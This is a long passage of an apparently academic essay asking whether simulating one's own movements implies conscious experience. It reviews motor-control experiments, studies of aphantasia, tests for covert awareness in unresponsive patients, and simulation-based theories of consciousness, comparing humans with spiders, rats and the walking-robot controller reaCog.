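Cruse and Schilling's own evidence from people is an effect that Elizabeth Fehrer and David Raab demonstrated in a basic experiment published in 1962, and that Odmar Neumann and Werner Klotz studied in more detail in 1994. As Cruse and Schilling describe it, participants learned to press a button when a single square appeared on a screen, but not when two squares appeared, one on each side of that position. The experimenters then showed the single square for about 30 milliseconds, followed by the two squares for longer. Participants pressed the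 button, although they reported seeing only the two squares.

Cruse and Schilling suggest that the memory for the two squares suppresses the experience of the single one, and that experience takes longer to arise than the response. If so, the same procedure can run with or without experience, depending on what competes with it. They conclude that we cannot infer experience from function even in people, so finding similar functions in insects does not show that insects have experience.

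The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. The participants had learned the rule and were ready to press before the square appeared, so the square only had to trigger a prepared response. They did not have to predict where the finger would go or compare two movements. People do not feel their pupils narrow in bright light, but that is no reason to think that planning also happens without experience.

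The participants were also awake, and presumably experienced the screen, the room and their own finger on the button. They lacked only the experience of the simulated movement. Klein and Barron's theory is about the capacity to have any experience at all, which everyone in the experiment had.

### Correcting a reach without noticing

Reaching for a target comes closer to simulation, because the brain has to track the arm as it moves. *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, 2013) reviews experiments in which the target moved after people had started to look and point at it.

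When people reach for a target that appears off to one side, their eyes jump to it and their hand sets off shortly afterwards. People see poorly while their eyes are jumping. In 1986, Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc shifted the target slightly during this jump on randomly chosen trials, and hid the hand from view once it began to move. No participant could report that the target had moved, but their hands landed further along by the same distance as the target's shift. These movements took about as long as those to a stationary target and showed no sign of a late, separate correction.

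The eyes' first jump normally falls about 10 per cent short of a target, so people are used to small errors when their eyes land. An error caused by the target shifting looks the same as an ordinary one.

To correct the reach, the brain had to compare the target's new position with the position of a hand the participants couldn't see. Signals from the muscles and joints would have helped, but they arrive late, and the correction was early and smooth. A forward model probably supplied part of the estimate of the hand's position. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can use a body model during a movement without noticing what it has corrected.

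Even when people notice that a target has moved, they may notice too late for the experience to have started the correction. In a 1991 experiment by Umberto Castiello, Yves Paulignan and Marc Jeannerod, people's hands began to adjust about 300 milliseconds before they became aware that the target had moved.

People can also be wrong about where their own hand has been. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, had 13 people draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed a computer's version of the line, which on some trials veered left or right by 2 to 10 degrees. To make the line look straight, participants had to draw at an angle in the opposite direction, and they consistently did. On a 20 cm line, a 10-degree correction would leave the hand about 3.5 cm to one side.

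After each trial, the researchers asked which way the hand had gone. Participants greatly underestimated how far it had deviated, and nine of the 13 got the direction wrong. They still judged the direction poorly in a second session, when they answered by drawing it with their eyes closed.

But these participants could watch the line as they drew it, so they could have kept it straight by reacting to what they saw, with little help from a model of the arm. The experiment is strong evidence that people know little about the details of their movements. The pointing experiment is better evidence that a body model guided the movement without participants noticing, because they couldn't see their hand.

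### A blind man in a cluttered corridor

The case of a patient known as TN shows that vision can guide walking without the person reporting that they see anything. Two strokes had destroyed the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain, and he was blind by ordinary clinical tests. *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), by Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues, describes how he walked down a corridor full of obstacles without his cane and did not bump into any of them. He denied seeing the obstacles and could not explain how he had avoided them.

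TN's eyes still sent signals to other parts of his brain, including the superior colliculus, which is central to Merker's theory. If the colliculus guided TN, the structure that supposedly supplies the experienced world was locating objects that he did not report experiencing. Klein and Barron can reply, as they do about blindsight in general, that he had lost visual content but kept the capacity for experience. He could presumably still feel the floor and hear his footsteps.

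TN had to fit his body through the spaces between obstacles, so his brain must have used some information about his width. He could have used it one step at a time, without trying out a whole route in advance. His case therefore concerns guiding movement as it happens, and a single walk by one man is weak evidence even for that. It is also hard to rule out that echoes helped him.

### Unreported or unexperienced?

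All these results depend on what people say, and people may deny having an experience that is faint or hard to describe. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, tested whether people who deny noticing a deviation know anything about it.

Thirty-one people used a joystick to steer a cursor to a target. On 79 per cent of trials, the computer rotated the cursor's path by about 20 degrees on average. After each trial, participants reported whether the path had deviated and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did not report about a third of the deviations, but they corrected deviations whether or not they reported them.

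When participants denied a deviation, their confidence fell as the cursor's largest error grew. Pereira and colleagues also calculated how much of the information behind each answer carried over into the confidence rating. The score was 0.96 for "no" answers and 0.99 for "yes" answers, where 1 means that people used all of the information. Participants tended to answer "no" when the evidence was unclear.

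The participants also relied on more than the cursor. Pereira and colleagues estimated that someone judging only by the cursor's largest error would have detected 42 per cent of the deviations, while the participants detected 67 per cent. The additional information may have included signals from the moving hand.

So a person who answers "no" may still have had a vague feeling that the movement went wrong. Unconscious information might instead have lowered their confidence. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that a plain "no" is weak evidence that someone experienced nothing. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025) describes a similar dispute about blindsight, which Phillips and others interpret as severely degraded conscious vision that patients are reluctant to report. On that view, TN might have had some visual experience of the obstacles.

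This worry applies less to the pointing experiment. Its target shifts were about the size of errors that people's eyes make all the time, so participants had little to notice. They may still have experienced some change in the reach and immediately forgotten it. They probably also felt their arms moving, and only the adjustment went unreported. There is therefore good evidence that people can be unaware of what a body model corrects during online use, but none of these people lacked the experience of moving.

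### Imagining a movement

Offline simulation is harder to separate from experience because most people who imagine a movement say they see or feel it. There are reasons to think they are also running a forward model. According to *One size Fitts’ all*, planning works much the same way for imagined and real actions, and uses both inverse and forward models. The two kinds of action activate overlapping, though partly distinct, brain areas.

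They also follow similar rules of timing. Fitts's law, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, relates the time a reach takes to the size and distance of its target:

time = a + b × log₂(2D / W)

D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants measured from people's movements. For a target 20 cm away and 5 cm wide, the logarithm is 3. Halving the width to 2.5 cm raises it to 4, so the reach takes longer by b. Imagined reaches show the same pattern.

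Imagined reaches to small targets take longer, possibly because people simulate the movement. But people may instead know from experience that small targets take longer to reach, and time their imagined reaches to match. *One size Fitts' all* acknowledges this alternative, known as tacit knowledge. The same alternative is a problem for any study that tries to detect simulation from response times.

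Researchers can look for offline simulation without experience in people with aphantasia. *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia* (Zeman, 2024) uses the term for people whose conscious waking imagery is absent or markedly reduced. Phillips puts the proportion at between 1 and 4 per cent of the population. Researchers usually identify them with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), which asks people to picture scenes such as a rising sun and rate 16 aspects of the images. Each rating runs from 1, for no image at all, to 5, for an image as vivid as normal sight, so the lowest possible total is 16.

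### Turning objects in the mind

In the best-known test of mental rotation, people look at drawings of two block shapes, one turned relative to the other, and decide whether the shapes are the same or mirror images. The larger the angle between them, the longer people take. Most say they imagine turning one shape until it matches the other.

People who report no imagery can do this too. *Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia* (Pounder, Jacob and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 people with lifelong aphantasia to 20 with typical imagery. The two groups were about equally accurate, and only those with the lowest possible VVIQ score were slower.

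Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, tested a larger group on the block shapes and on drawings of a human figure. For the drawings, participants had to work out which of the figure's hands held a certain shape. People with aphantasia were slower on both tasks but more accurate. Like other people, they took longer as the angle of rotation grew. People with typical imagery reported that they generally imagined the whole object turning, while those with aphantasia reported that they preferred to analyse it using logical criteria.

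In a brain-imaging experiment by Paul, Roberts and colleagues (2026), *Neural correlates of mental rotation in aphantasia*, people with aphantasia were as fast at mental rotation as people without it, and less accurate only when the shapes differed by 150 degrees. They also had more activity in frontal and parietal regions, which Paul and colleagues interpret as extra effort to make up for the missing imagery. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* found that in earlier experiments, people with aphantasia were as accurate as others or more accurate, but often slower.

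Response times could rise with angle even if people solve the task analytically, so the rise is weaker evidence of mental rotation than it once seemed. For example, someone might check whether a shape's short arm lies to the left or right of its long arm, and matching up the arms is harder when the two shapes point in very different directions. Success at the task therefore does not establish that people with aphantasia mentally rotate anything.

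Pounder and colleagues' experiment also included a task that resembles planning. Participants had to work out the fewest moves needed to rearrange three coloured balls to match a pattern, without touching the balls. People with aphantasia were as accurate as the others but took longer as the number of moves increased. They could evidently plan without visual imagery. But they might have silently rehearsed the moves in words, such as "red across, then blue on top", and inner speech is also an experience.

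Blocks and balls are not parts of the body, so a better test for body simulation is to show people a drawing of a hand at some angle and have them judge whether it is a left or a right hand. *Implicit motor imagery* explains that people seem to solve this by mentally moving their own hand into the position shown. They take longer and make more mistakes when the position would be awkward for a real hand, and their response time is similar to the time the real movement takes. Joints don't limit how people can imagine turning a block, because a block has none.

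Researchers call this imagery "implicit" because nobody tells participants to imagine anything. *Implicit motor imagery* also calls the simulation unconscious, but people can experience a movement without being told to imagine it. Someone looking at the drawings may well feel their own hand begin to turn.

### Do people with aphantasia simulate movements?

Dupont, Papaxanthis and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Explicit and implicit motor simulations are impaired in individuals with aphantasia*. They used a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex to make a muscle in the index finger twitch. In most people, imagining the feeling of using that finger makes the twitch stronger, because the pathway from brain to muscle becomes easier to excite.

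Fourteen people with aphantasia and 14 without it imagined pinching their finger and thumb together. When they tried to imagine how the pinch felt, the twitch grew by an average of 23 per cent in people with typical imagery. In people with aphantasia, it was 7 per cent smaller than at rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group's twitch changed reliably when they tried to imagine how the pinch looked.

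People with aphantasia might not have tried to imagine the movement because they believed they couldn't. Dupont and colleagues therefore also showed everyone a video of a pinch, since watching an action normally excites the motor system without any effort to imagine it. The twitch grew by 15 per cent in the typical group and shrank by 12 per cent in the aphantasia group.

If the twitch is a good measure of simulation, these people lacked both the experience and the simulation, so they are not a case of one without the other. But the groups were small, and responses varied widely within them. The twitch may also miss some simulation, because a person might run a forward model without making the path to the finger more excitable, just as reaCog tests a step on its body model without sending commands to its motors.

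Other recent studies found a partial difference between people with and without aphantasia. Kwaśniak, Zapała and colleagues (2025), in *Motor imagery in individuals with congenital aphantasia*, used light to measure blood oxygen in the brains of 20 people, half of them with aphantasia, as they imagined movements. The aphantasia group had a weaker signal in the right motor cortex and part of the right frontal lobe, and seemed to rely on verbal knowledge or the feel of the movement.

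The second strategy, feeling the movement, still involves experience. In *Motor imagery abilities in individuals who experience aphantasia* (Wright, Scott and Esselaar, 2026), 194 people with the lowest possible VVIQ score rated how well they could imagine various movements. They could not see the movements in their minds, but they reported that feeling them was noticeably easier, though still difficult. Making each movement just before imagining it may have helped them feel it.

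Aphantasia therefore does not always mean experiencing nothing when imagining movement. *No increase in corticospinal excitability during motor simulation*, a commentary on Dupont and colleagues' experiment, cites an estimate that 24 per cent of people with aphantasia lack imagery in every sense, 30 per cent lack only visual imagery, and the remaining 46 per cent keep imagery in one or more other senses. The commentary recommends testing these groups separately. Dupont and colleagues had not done so, although their participants gave low ratings for both seeing and feeling imagined movement.

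Researchers could start with the hand drawings, testing whether awkward hand positions still slow down people who report neither seeing nor feeling imagined movements. They could then change the posture of the participants' own hands, out of sight, and see whether the slowest positions changed too. General knowledge about hands would not easily explain such a change, so it would be fairly good evidence of a body model running offline in people who report no experience of it.

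### Unconscious imagery or a different method?

Michel, Morales, Block and a colleague think such a case already exists in visual imagery. In their letter *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, they argue that most people with aphantasia form images without being aware of them. These people can use the images in reasoning without experiencing them, they argue, much like Block's imagined superblindsight patient. They call this "blank access".

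Part of their evidence comes from a brain imaging experiment, reported in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, in which people with strong and weak imagery remembered a picture for a few seconds. The researchers used activity in the early visual cortex to reconstruct what people were remembering, and this worked equally well for both groups. The better the information in that activity, the more precise people's answers were, even among those who reported no imagery.

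Other researchers think that people with aphantasia succeed by different means. In *The Visualizer's Fallacy*, Scholz (2024) objects to doubting their reports of having no imagery just because they pass tests that other people pass with imagery. Phillips cites evidence that some use other methods. Most people remember horizontal and vertical stripes better than slanted ones, but Rebecca Keogh and colleagues did not find this pattern in people with aphantasia, perhaps because the participants remembered a label such as "two o'clock". MX, a man who had lost his imagery, did worse on a spatial task when he had to keep saying "the" aloud, which suggests that he had been using words.

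Verbal methods can't easily explain every result. Phillips describes an experiment by Knight and colleagues in which striped patches appeared for only a quarter of a second before another image masked them, leaving little time to think of a verbal label. People with the lowest VVIQ score still remembered the angle of the stripes as well as others. When MX judged rotated letters, his brain produced an electrical signal that normally accompanies mental rotation.

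In a 2025 experiment by Chang and colleagues, sixteen people with aphantasia and a comparison group looked at striped patches in a scanner and then tried to imagine them. In both groups, a computer program could identify which patch someone was trying to imagine from activity in the visual cortex. But a program trained on activity recorded while people looked at the patches could identify imagined ones only in the comparison group. Matson (2025), in *Mind blindness decoded*, an announcement from the University of New South Wales, described the result as evidence that people with aphantasia have a blueprint for imagery that they cannot consciously see. Blomkvist, in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, is more cautious.

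Blomkvist argues that unconscious imagery should have the same content and format as seeing, because that likeness is supposed to explain how imagery helps with visual tasks. If the activity in aphantasia differs from seeing in content or format, it is unclear why it should be called imagery. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, draw a similar conclusion from the result. The result still shows that a brain can hold information about an absent pattern when the person reports no image of it.

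The comparison with blindsight is also imperfect. Bartolomeo and Arcangeli point out in *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight* (2026) that people with blindsight usually do only slightly better than chance and feel that they are guessing. People with aphantasia often do as well as anyone and are sure of their answers. For example, they know that spinach is darker than lettuce even if they can't picture either. This makes aphantasia more like Block's superblindsight than actual blindsight, but it is also consistent with their using ordinary factual knowledge, which doesn't require an image.

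People with aphantasia seem to lack some of the physical responses that usually accompany imagery. Phillips reports that their pupils do not narrow when they try to imagine something bright, and that frightening stories barely affect how much they sweat, although frightening pictures do. Michel and colleagues suggest that participants may not have followed the instructions, because trying to form an image can feel impossible to someone who is never aware of one. But the sweating experiment only required people to read, and the researchers checked that they had understood the stories. If the participants had unconscious images, those images lacked some of the usual effects of conscious ones.

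Ian Phillips proposes a third explanation, which distinguishes imagery of objects' appearance from spatial imagery, which represents where things are and how they are arranged. Brain damage can impair either kind and spare the other. The VVIQ asks about vividness, so someone could get the lowest score and still have good spatial imagery. This would explain why people with aphantasia perform normally at mental rotation, without assuming they have unconscious pictures. It also fits an experiment by Liu and Bartolomeo, which *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* summarises. People with aphantasia compared imagined objects, faces and layouts as accurately as others did, but were slower at everything except the spatial questions.

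Spatial imagery might be conscious. Many people can sense where the door is behind them without picturing it, and would not call this a vivid image. Phillips cites a survey in which 30 per cent of people with the lowest VVIQ score reported occasional brief flashes of imagery. A rating of "no image at all" can therefore leave out both a spatial sense of the scene and brief flashes of imagery.

Phillips's explanation seems the most plausible for mental rotation, though analytic methods seem to account for some of the results. If it is right, aphantasia shows that people can simulate without experiencing a picture, but not that they can simulate without experiencing anything. The evidence is weaker still for body simulation, because no study has yet found people who demonstrably try out movements on a body model while reporting neither the sight nor the feel of them. Such a finding would also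 matter to doctors, who treat brain activity that looks like imagined movement as a sign of consciousness in some unresponsive patients.

It would not decide whether a simulating animal can have experience, because everyone in these studies was already conscious.

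## Why is imagined movement accepted as a sign of consciousness in unresponsive patients?

Patients in a vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes, sleep and wake but do nothing that looks deliberate. If a patient sometimes reaches for an object or follows it with their eyes, the usual diagnosis is a minimally conscious state. Both diagnoses depend on movement, so doctors can easily miss a patient who is aware but cannot move. Since 2006, researchers have looked for such patients by asking unresponsive people to imagine moving and recording their brain activity.

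### Tennis in the scanner

Adrian Owen and colleagues reported the first case, a young woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006). Drayson describes the procedure in *Intentional action and the post-coma patient*. The patient lay in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and heard a recorded instruction to imagine either playing tennis or walking from room to room in her home. After 30 seconds another recording told her to relax, and 30 seconds later the next task began. She heard each instruction ten times.

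When twelve healthy volunteers imagined playing tennis, the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, became active. When they imagined walking through their homes, other areas became active, including one that responds to places. The patient's brain activity was indistinguishable from theirs. Owen and colleagues concluded that she was "beyond any doubt" aware of herself and her surroundings.

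Only the tennis task clearly involves simulating a movement of the body. The navigation task is more like the activity in a rat's hippocampus that represents successive positions along a maze path. Neither task required planning, because the patient did not have to choose between strokes or routes.

In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues tried the same tasks with 54 patients, 23 of whom had a diagnosis of vegetative state. Five patients could change their brain activity on request. Four of them were in the vegetative group, though further bedside tests found signs of awareness in two of those four. One patient then used the tasks to answer questions about family and past life, imagining tennis for one answer and a familiar place for the other. The activity matched the correct answer to five of six questions, and there was almost none for the sixth. Random guessing would get five answers right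 in a row about once in 32 attempts.

Drayson explains that when someone picks up a ringing phone, we infer that they heard it because that best explains what they did. We don't draw a similar conclusion when a pupil widens in dim light. The patient's response seems more like picking up the phone. It followed an instruction she had to understand, continued for half a minute with only her memory of the instruction to sustain it, and stopped on cue. It also took place in a human brain that had presumably supported experience until the injury.

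Simulated movement is only a small part of the case for consciousness in these patients. It gives people who can't use their muscles a way to obey a command, and other ways are just as acceptable. In the largest study so far, some patients had to imagine opening and closing a hand, while others had to attempt the movement or tell sounds or images apart.

### One in four

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 adults at six centres. Cognitive motor dissociation is a condition in which a patient's brain responds to commands but their body does not. Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded on fMRI, EEG (which records electrical activity through the scalp) or both. About half of the 60 had already shown other signs of awareness, such as following things with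 their eyes, while about 28 had been diagnosed as being in a coma or vegetative state.

The tests also miss many people. Another 112 patients could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, but only 43 of them (38 per cent) responded on fMRI or EEG. The tasks require attention and memory for minutes at a time, and up to 30 per cent of healthy volunteers in some small groups also failed them. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) mentions a patient who failed a similar test but later recovered enough to report that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

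The 25 and 38 per cent figures are surprisingly close. Suppose the tests gave no false positives and detected 38 per cent of the patients who could follow commands in both groups. For 25 per cent of the unresponsive patients to test positive, about 65 per cent of them would have to be able to follow commands, which seems very high. Patients whose main problem is paralysis may be better at the tasks than patients who can move but are confused. Some of the 60 unresponsive patients who tested positive may also have been false positives, especially as one positive result on any task was enough to count.

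Bodien and colleagues used strict statistical thresholds to prevent false positives. But among patients who had both tests, fMRI and EEG results hardly agreed, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A positive result on one test therefore gets little confirmation from the other. Patients' awareness may have changed between tests, or the two methods may detect different abilities.

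Drowsiness can produce a false positive in an EEG test of imagined movement. Suppose a patient hears all the commands to imagine moving a hand in one block and all the commands to rest in another, and grows drowsy in between. Her EEG will differ between the blocks even if she has not understood a word. If the analysis treats 50 trials in a block as 50 independent pieces of evidence, that difference could be counted as a response. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, published in November 2026, reports that one widely cited result on imagined movement depended on treating trials this way. The study applied published analyses to recordings of patients who had received no command, so any positive result had to be false. It also describes European and US guidelines as recommending these tests only weakly, although Hawkins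 writes that many professional societies now recommend them routinely.

The responses seem to reflect a real difference between patients, because they help predict recovery. Hawkins cites a study by Claassen and colleagues in which unresponsive patients whose brains responded to commands were over four times as likely as the others to be able, a year later, to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* summarises another study, in which 7 of 50 patients without behavioural signs of awareness responded to commands on a test that measures blood oxygen with light. These seven also tended to do better. However, a less damaged brain might be more likely both to recover and to react automatically to speech, so the link with recovery is only indirect evidence of consciousness.

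### Could the words alone be enough?

Owen's first report drew two published objections. Nachev and Husain (2007), in *Comment on “Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State”*, pointed out that words associated with an action can activate the brain areas for that action without any intention, and sometimes without awareness. They suggested comparing "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis", which contains the same key words. They also saw no evidence that the patient had decided to cooperate, since nobody would have concluded that she had refused if her brain had not responded.

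Greenberg (2007), in a comment with the same title, suspected that the last words of each instruction, which always named the thing to imagine, may have triggered the patient's brain response. He proposed playing her a sentence that wasn't an instruction, such as "Sharleen was playing tennis", or asking her to imagine visiting her home after playing tennis. If she understood the second request, the brain areas involved in imagining her home should respond, even though the request ends with tennis.

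Owen and colleagues replied that ordinary sentences containing the same key words produced no sustained activity in the relevant areas of a healthy brain. They added that words heard without awareness usually have brief effects, whereas the patient's activity lasted 30 seconds. This makes Greenberg's explanation less likely, but a healthy brain is an imperfect control for an injured one, because damage might remove whatever normally stops the word "tennis" from triggering such long activity.

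Monti's yes-or-no questions are a stronger reply. The cue was the word "answer" for both tasks, so it could not have determined which brain areas became active. The patient had to remember which task meant "yes", understand the question and recall the fact. This also partly meets Nachev and Husain's demand for evidence of choice. But the evidence comes from one patient, and most patients who respond to commands have never answered a question this way.

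Nachev and Hacker (2010) raise a broader problem in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*. The supplementary motor area and its neighbours respond in much the same way to almost any movement, and fMRI barely distinguishes making a movement from holding one back. They argue that we can use brain activity to identify which of several things a person is doing only if we already know that the person is doing one of them. Researchers know this about a healthy volunteer who has agreed to imagine tennis, but it was what they were trying to find out about the 2006 patient.

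Drayson accepts that the brain activity may reflect imagery but questions whether the patient produced it on purpose. A tune can come to mind because you are trying to remember it, or it can get stuck there against your will. Researchers would have to scan healthy people while images of tennis came to them involuntarily to learn whether the scans distinguish deliberate from involuntary imagery, and it is unclear how they could arrange that.

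Drayson's distinction may matter less for the question of experience, though, because people usually hear a tune that is stuck in their head even if they didn't choose to imagine it. If the instruction caused the patient to experience an unbidden image of tennis, she was conscious even though she did nothing intentionally. Greenberg's suggestion is a more serious objection, because a word might set off brain activity without any experience. Aphantasia also leaves open the possibility that some imagery is unconscious.

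### Klein's alternative

Klein, Barron's co-author, thinks the responsive patients are probably conscious but rejects the usual argument for it. *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State* (Klein, 2017) compares them with people who have severe akinetic mutism, who cannot form intentions to act and keep to them, so they may lie still and silent without being paralysed. The condition can resemble a vegetative state. *Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in Akinetic Mutism?* describes a patient with damage to both frontal lobes whose long unresponsiveness and disordered EEG were compatible with that diagnosis.

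In *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, a post about his work with Will Davies, the philosopher Neil Levy compares patients who respond to the instruction to imagine tennis with people who have akinetic mutism. With the right prompt, people with akinetic mutism can do surprisingly complex things, such as reading something and answering questions about it, but they do not start these activities by themselves. The patients who respond to the tennis instruction have damage in much the same parts of the brain, so the instruction may supply an impulse that they cannot produce themselves. They would then be following the command without the intentional agency that Owen attributed to his patient.

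Klein thinks unresponsive patients are conscious because of reports from people who can talk. People with milder akinetic mutism describe a strangely empty state of mind, and some who recover remember what happened around them while they were ill. Klein suggests that unresponsive patients likewise have experience with very little content.

Levy is not convinced. People with akinetic mutism may describe their state only because someone prompts them, as with other things they do. Those who recover may be recalling information that their brains stored without any experience at the time. His strongest objection is that it is risky to draw conclusions about the most severely affected patients from milder cases. The doubt about memory would apply to almost anyone's recollection of this morning, unless there is a specific reason to think that brain injury lets the brain store memories without experience.

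A researcher at Western University, where Owen works, replied to Levy that Klein's argument seems to apply to bedside tests as well. Squeezing a doctor's hand on request is also a prompted response. Levy partly agreed, saying that some responses doctors count as signs of minimal consciousness may be too simple and well practised to require consciousness. If so, some bedside tests have the same problem as tests of imagined movement.

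### What a spider, a rat or a robot lacks

With a patient, the question is whether a capacity for experience has survived an injury. With an animal or a robot, it is whether the capacity was ever there. The patient who answered questions has several sources of support that the others lack:

| Support for inferring experience | Patient who answered questions | *Portia* spider on the tower | Rat with the brain–machine interface | ReaCog |
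|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates a movement of its own body | Probably, in the tennis task | Not shown | Not shown, since the signals represent places | Yes |
| Uses a new rule given in words | Yes | No | No, it learns through reward | No |
| Keeps an absent thing in mind | For about 30 seconds, stopping on cue | Remembers a goal or route after losing sight of the prey | For several seconds, with constant feedback | Runs a simulation for up to four seconds of simulated time |
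| Others of its kind report experience | Yes | No | No | No |

ReaCog does best on the first row, which matters least to doctors. The rat comes closest to doing what the patients do. *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026), an announcement from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, reports that unresponsive patients in intensive care controlled a computer tone through EEG. *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) adds that they could make the pitch rise and fall. This is much like how the rats in Lai's experiment moved an object on a display. The patients could be told what to do, whereas the rats had to learn it, but this is a difference in language and not obviously one in experience.

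The second row is good evidence of understanding and access. A patient who hears once that tennis means "yes" and then uses the rule to answer a question has made the information available for reasoning. Nothing the spider does requires this flexibility. But an engineer could imitate it in a robot by giving reaCog speech recognition, a store of facts about someone's family, and a rule for simulating one movement for "yes" and another for "no". The robot could keep up the simulation for 30 seconds and stop at the word "relax". Few people would take this as strong evidence that the robot felt anything, so much of the case for the patient must come from the last row.

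Klein's argument about patients depends even more heavily on that row, because spiders and rats cannot describe their state of mind after recovering. Klein and Barron instead base their case for insects on shared processing. The studies of patients cannot test that case, because they included only humans.

These studies are more useful as a warning about negative results. Some patients followed commands at the bedside but not in the scanner. Similarly, an animal that fails a planning test may be able to plan but unable to show it in that task.

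## Which theories of consciousness give body simulation a role?

A fruit fly or a robot can never report what it was like to simulate a movement, as a recovered patient can, so researchers need a theory of what experience depends on to judge whether it was like anything. On a few of the many available theories, simulation is central to experience. On others, it is a useful ability that has little to do with experience, and on at least two, no amount of planning would make an ordinary robot conscious.

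### Thought as simulated action

The neurophysiologist Germund Hesslow gives simulation one of the largest roles. Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, proposes that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. His theory has three assumptions:

1. The brain can prepare an action much as it normally would, but stop before the muscles move.
2. The brain can activate its own sensory areas in much the same way as seeing, hearing or touching something does.
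3. Preparing an action can activate the sensory areas as the action's likely results would, even if the action never takes place.

Because of the third assumption, simulations can form chains. Someone who imagines reaching for a cup gets an impression of their hand at the cup, which prompts them to imagine lifting it, and so on.

Hesslow thinks there is strong evidence for the first two assumptions. In one case he cites, Schwoebel and colleagues asked a patient with damage to both parietal lobes to imagine moving a hand. The hand actually moved, and the patient did not know it. We would expect this if imagining a movement means preparing it and holding it back. The evidence for the third assumption is less direct. For example, when people imagine tilting a glass of water themselves, they are better at predicting how far it can tilt before it spills.

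Hesslow uses the third assumption to explain an experiment that Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman published in 1949. A rat found food at both ends of a T-shaped maze, in a dark box on the left and a light box on the right. The researchers then gave it electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, the rat went right, although nothing bad had happened to it on the left. Hesslow suggests that when the rat began to turn left, its brain produced the sight of the dark box, which now frightened it enough to stop the turn. If so, the rat was testing an action in advance without consulting a mental map.

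Hesslow calls an inner world an "unavoidable consequence" of simulation, because an animal that can prepare actions and produce their sensory results internally can do something very like acting and perceiving while cut off from its surroundings. He compares mental images to people on television, whom a viewer can see without anyone being inside the set because the right pattern of light reaches the eye.

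This is a plausible account of where the contents of imagination come from, but it assumes that the animal experiences what it perceives. If a rat has an experience when it sees a dark box, it probably also has one when it internally produces nearly the same brain activity, but if seeing involves no experience, the simulation resembles a process without experience. ReaCog replaces real sensor readings with predicted ones when it simulates steps, so it has an inner world in Hesslow's functional sense. The theory doesn't settle whether ReaCog experiences that world, because that depends on whether it experiences anything when its real feet touch the ground. Hesslow allows that Chalmers seems to mean more by the hard problem than finding the mechanism that produces an inner world.

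Baldassarre and Granato (2019), in *Representation Internal-Manipulation (RIM)*, do try to explain the experience. They attribute it to people creating and controlling an imagined reality, which they perceive and feel through the same mechanisms they use for the outside world. This leaves the same gap as Hesslow's explanation, because it assumes that people feel the imagined reality. It also requires much more than reaCog can do. In their theory, a conscious system breaks its representations of objects, goals and plans into parts, recombines them, and makes them more abstract or more specific, whereas reaCog only tries out existing leg movements one at a time.

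### Representing what is not there

In *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* (2019), Kanai, Chang and colleagues propose that the core function of consciousness is to generate representations of things that may not be reaching the senses at the time, using a model learned through interaction with the world. On their account, consciousness evolved when organisms became able to run internal simulations.

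Kanai and colleagues explain "generating" with an autoencoder, a type of artificial neural network. Its encoder compresses an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into an image. After training, the decoder can also work alone, producing a new image from a new list of numbers. They think the brain does something similar when it sends predictions from higher areas down towards the senses.

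Kanai and colleagues' evidence includes a patient known as DF, whose brain damage left her unable to recognise objects by sight. She could not report the angle of a slot, but she turned a letter to the correct angle when trying to post it through. If the lights went out and she had to wait a few seconds before acting, she failed. They conclude that people can use visual information as it arrives without being aware of it, but need consciousness to keep it for later use.

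They also cite experiments in which a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye. If the tone and the puff overlap, people learn to blink at the tone whether or not they notice the connection. If there is a gap between the tone and the puff, people seem to learn only if they notice the connection.

This is some of the best evidence that offline simulation is more closely connected to experience than online use of a model is. But DF's brain damage may have separately removed her awareness of shapes and her memory for them, in which case her failure would not show that one requires the other. Kanai and colleagues also acknowledge experiments suggesting that some working memory operates without awareness. And even if the human brain needs consciousness to bridge a gap of a few seconds, other systems may not, since an electronic timer does it easily.

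Kanai and colleagues set the hard problem aside and look for functions that require consciousness in the sense of being awake and able to report with confidence what one perceives. People who are conscious in this sense are better at bridging delays, but that is not yet a reason to think that anything that bridges delays has experience.

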